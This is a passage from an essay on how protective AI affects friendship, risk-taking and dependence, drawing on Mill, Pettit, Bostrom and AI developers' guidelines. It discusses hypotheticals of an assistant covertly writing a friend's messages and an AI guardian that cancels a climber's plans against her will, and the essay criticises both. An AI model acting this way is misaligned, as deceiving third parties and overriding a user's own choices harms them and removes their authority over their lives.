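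The assistant should not do this, but it could still help in other ways. If Joan asks it to remind her of Maria's birthday, the reminder helps her act on the regard she already has for Maria. A useful test is whether the help would still work if both friends knew about it. Maria would hardly object to the reminder, but she would mind learning who wrote the replies.

This case supports the worry better than any other, because the loss would be so hard to detect. Unlike the climber, Maria and Joan don't know that there is anything to complain about. Ruan and colleagues define relational well-being as covering both the perception and the actuality of good relationships, so they can agree that Maria has lost something. But their indicators include satisfaction with relationships, loneliness and the frequency of contact, and Maria would score well on all of these. Developers who rewarded an AI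 for raising such scores could end up rewarding it for deceiving her.

Askell and colleagues describe manipulation as corrosive, and they want Claude to be honest and considerate towards people in a conversation even when it isn't acting on their behalf. This is a better safeguard here than any measure of well-being, because a rule against deceiving people protects a friendship without anyone having to measure it.

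A companion that cannot leave raises a different problem. It removes the risk that the user will be rejected or lose someone who has tired of them. The good at stake is the regard of someone with a mind of their own. Nobody is forcing Joan to do anything in this case, and nobody is wronged if the companion has no interests, but the user has something other than a friend.

Ruan and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't confide in someone as a friend does, because it has no fears or memories of its own to share. People in close relationships also give things up for each other, but a chatbot gives up nothing by staying with someone, because it has nothing else to do. Ruan and colleagues give the example of Alice, who dislikes driving but collects Bill from the airport, and Bill, who moves to Palo Alto for Alice's career although he would rather live in New York.

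Such a companion is still worth having for someone like Bloom's man with dementia, whom nobody visits, but it is a poor replacement for friends when a person could have them. In one three-week experiment that Ruan and colleagues describe, people assigned to more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with their interactions with other people.

The companion also doesn't make its user safe from loss, as Replika's users discovered. Ruan and colleagues cite a New York Times article about a woman who was in love with ChatGPT. About once a week, after every 30,000 words or so, her companion lost its memories of her, and each time she grieved as if after a breakup. Although it would never leave her for somebody else, she lost it far more often than most people lose a partner.

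### The climber

An AI guardian could run a climber's phone and car. If it calculated that a route was too dangerous, it would refuse to drive her to the mountain and cancel her booking at the hut. This would remove the danger of death and injury. The goods at stake are the climb, with the skill and nerve it takes, and her authority over her own life.

Climbers tolerate most of the danger in climbing rather than value it. They carry ropes and study forecasts, and they don't complain that a sound rope has spoiled the route. But they still choose to climb, though they could avoid all the danger by staying at home. Some climb without ropes because they want everything to depend on their own skill. For them, some danger is probably part of the activity, whether or not climbing that way is wise.

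An AI guardian should tell a person what it knows about a risk and let her decide whether to take it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. An AI guardian can nearly always give a warning, so it can seldom use Mill's justification for force.

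If she climbs, rescuers may have to risk their lives to reach her, and her son could lose his mother, so they have good reason to try to talk her out of it. But we let parents become soldiers and deep-sea fishermen, and no court would forbid a mother to climb, so it would be strange to let an AI forbid it.

A defender of the guardian can point out that a climber who dies at thirty loses decades in which she could have flourished, raising her son, keeping her friends and climbing other mountains. This counts against the claim that safety never makes up for what people lose. It would even justify stopping her if the only alternative were to let her walk into a storm she knew nothing about. But there is usually a better alternative, because forecasts, training and quick rescue can save many climbers without stopping any of them. A protective AI should therefore be judged by how much it adds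 to the least intrusive protection that works. By that standard, the guardian saves only those climbers who would hear the warning and go anyway.

### Keeping some risks

Perhaps an AI could protect people the way a good lifeguard does, intervening only when something goes badly wrong. Most swimmers forget the lifeguard is there. This works well for friendship, because the AI can look after Maria's health and income without needing to influence Joan's feelings, and both women will have more time for each other if they are well and out of debt.

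It works less well for activities in which danger matters. Suppose a drone follows the climber and will catch her if she falls. If she knows about it, she is in little danger and needs little courage. If she doesn't, she can be as brave as ever, but her protectors are deceiving her about her own life. A reliable drone removes the danger from the moment it takes off, even if it never has to act, whereas the device in Joan's brain did no harm until it started to work.

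People might instead decide for themselves which risks to keep, as Laukkonen and colleagues would like. The climber could switch the drone off. This is the right approach for competent adults, but it has limits. Once most people accept a form of protection, those who refuse it may be put at a disadvantage. Insurers could charge the climber more for going without a drone, and the mountain hut could turn her away. People also can't choose every kind of exposure for themselves. For example, Maria can't decide on her own that Joan will be free.

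A third suggestion is that people could create new challenges to replace the ones that AI removed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "solved world" where technology can do everything useful better than people can. If nobody needs to work, or even to exercise, people may have no reason to do anything difficult. Bostrom suggests that they could still give themselves artificial purposes, as players do in games. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but they accept a rule against it because they want to play golf. Other people can also supply purposes that a machine can't take over. For example, a grandmother may want her grandchild to sing at her birthday party, even if a machine could sing better.

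An obvious objection is that a risk someone can cancel at will differs from a real one. When pack ice crushed Ernest Shackleton's ship in 1915, his crew had no way to call for rescue. A climber who can summon a drone at any moment may need great determination not to call it, but she never learns how she would behave with no way out. Her danger also serves no purpose beyond the challenge, whereas a firefighter risks her life to save someone else's.

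People could make the risk real by giving up the means of escape, for example by sailing alone across an ocean after telling everyone not to send help. But if the sailor later begged for rescue, a guardian that kept the agreement would have to let her drown. Hardly anyone would want to build such a guardian or should build one. So in a very safe world, certain kinds of courage probably would disappear. As with Butler's compassion in heaven, this would be a real change in what people could be, but preserving that courage wouldn't justify letting sailors drown.

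In Bostrom's solved world, friends would still be free to leave each other unless somebody designed technology to stop them, so friendship wouldn't need an artificial substitute for danger.

### Depending on the protector

An AI that protects people from bad luck also makes them vulnerable in a new way, because they come to depend on the AI and on whoever owns it. If the residents of a city sell their cars and forget how to drive, they will need the company that runs the driverless cars. That company could double its fares, or refuse to take people to a protest against it. Driverless cars are still an improvement on human drivers, but the city would be unwise to let one company control all of them.

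Pettit's account of domination explains what is wrong with depending on one company, even if the company never abuses that dependence. He argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices without being subject to the other's control. Someone whose income, transport and medical care all come from one company is in a milder version of Nora's position in *A Doll's House*, however good the service is.

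A friend can also leave whenever she likes, but this doesn't make her a tyrant, because she can withdraw only her own companionship. The owner of a protective AI might be able to withdraw almost everything a person lives on, and could use that power to make them comply with unrelated demands. A company that changes its rules or goes bankrupt can also leave millions of people without protection on the same day, whereas friendships end one at a time. Finally, a friend's freedom to leave is part of what makes her a friend, but people don't value their insurance more because the insurer could cancel it.

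Pettit's remedy is to give people control over the power that protects them. In one of his examples, a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks her to return it only at a day's notice. The friend may refuse to hand it over tonight, but she doesn't dominate the drinker, because she is following instructions that the drinker can change. The same is true of the assistant that blocks gambling sites at a man's request, provided he really can change the instruction and the company can't.

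This is a second reason for wanting user-authored protection, besides the fact that people know best what they value. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities to be able to switch providers, and they want independent auditors to check what providers do. But people can leave a provider only if they can manage without it for a while, and those who have stopped practising a skill often perform worse when they lose the AI that replaced it. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore suggest judging an assistant partly by whether its users are learning to do the task themselves, or at least to supervise it. Governments would also have to limit what any provider may do, for instance by requiring long notice and a right of appeal before it cuts off someone's income, because otherwise a new provider may have as much power over people as the old one did.

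Finally, an AI that answered to nobody would dominate everyone it protected, even if it treated them perfectly. Both developers try to prevent this. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI wants its models to support correction and shutdown. These precautions are sensible, but they leave people dependent on whoever does the correcting. A company that can fix an AI's mistakes can also change whom the AI protects and on what terms, so the people it protects need some control over the company too.
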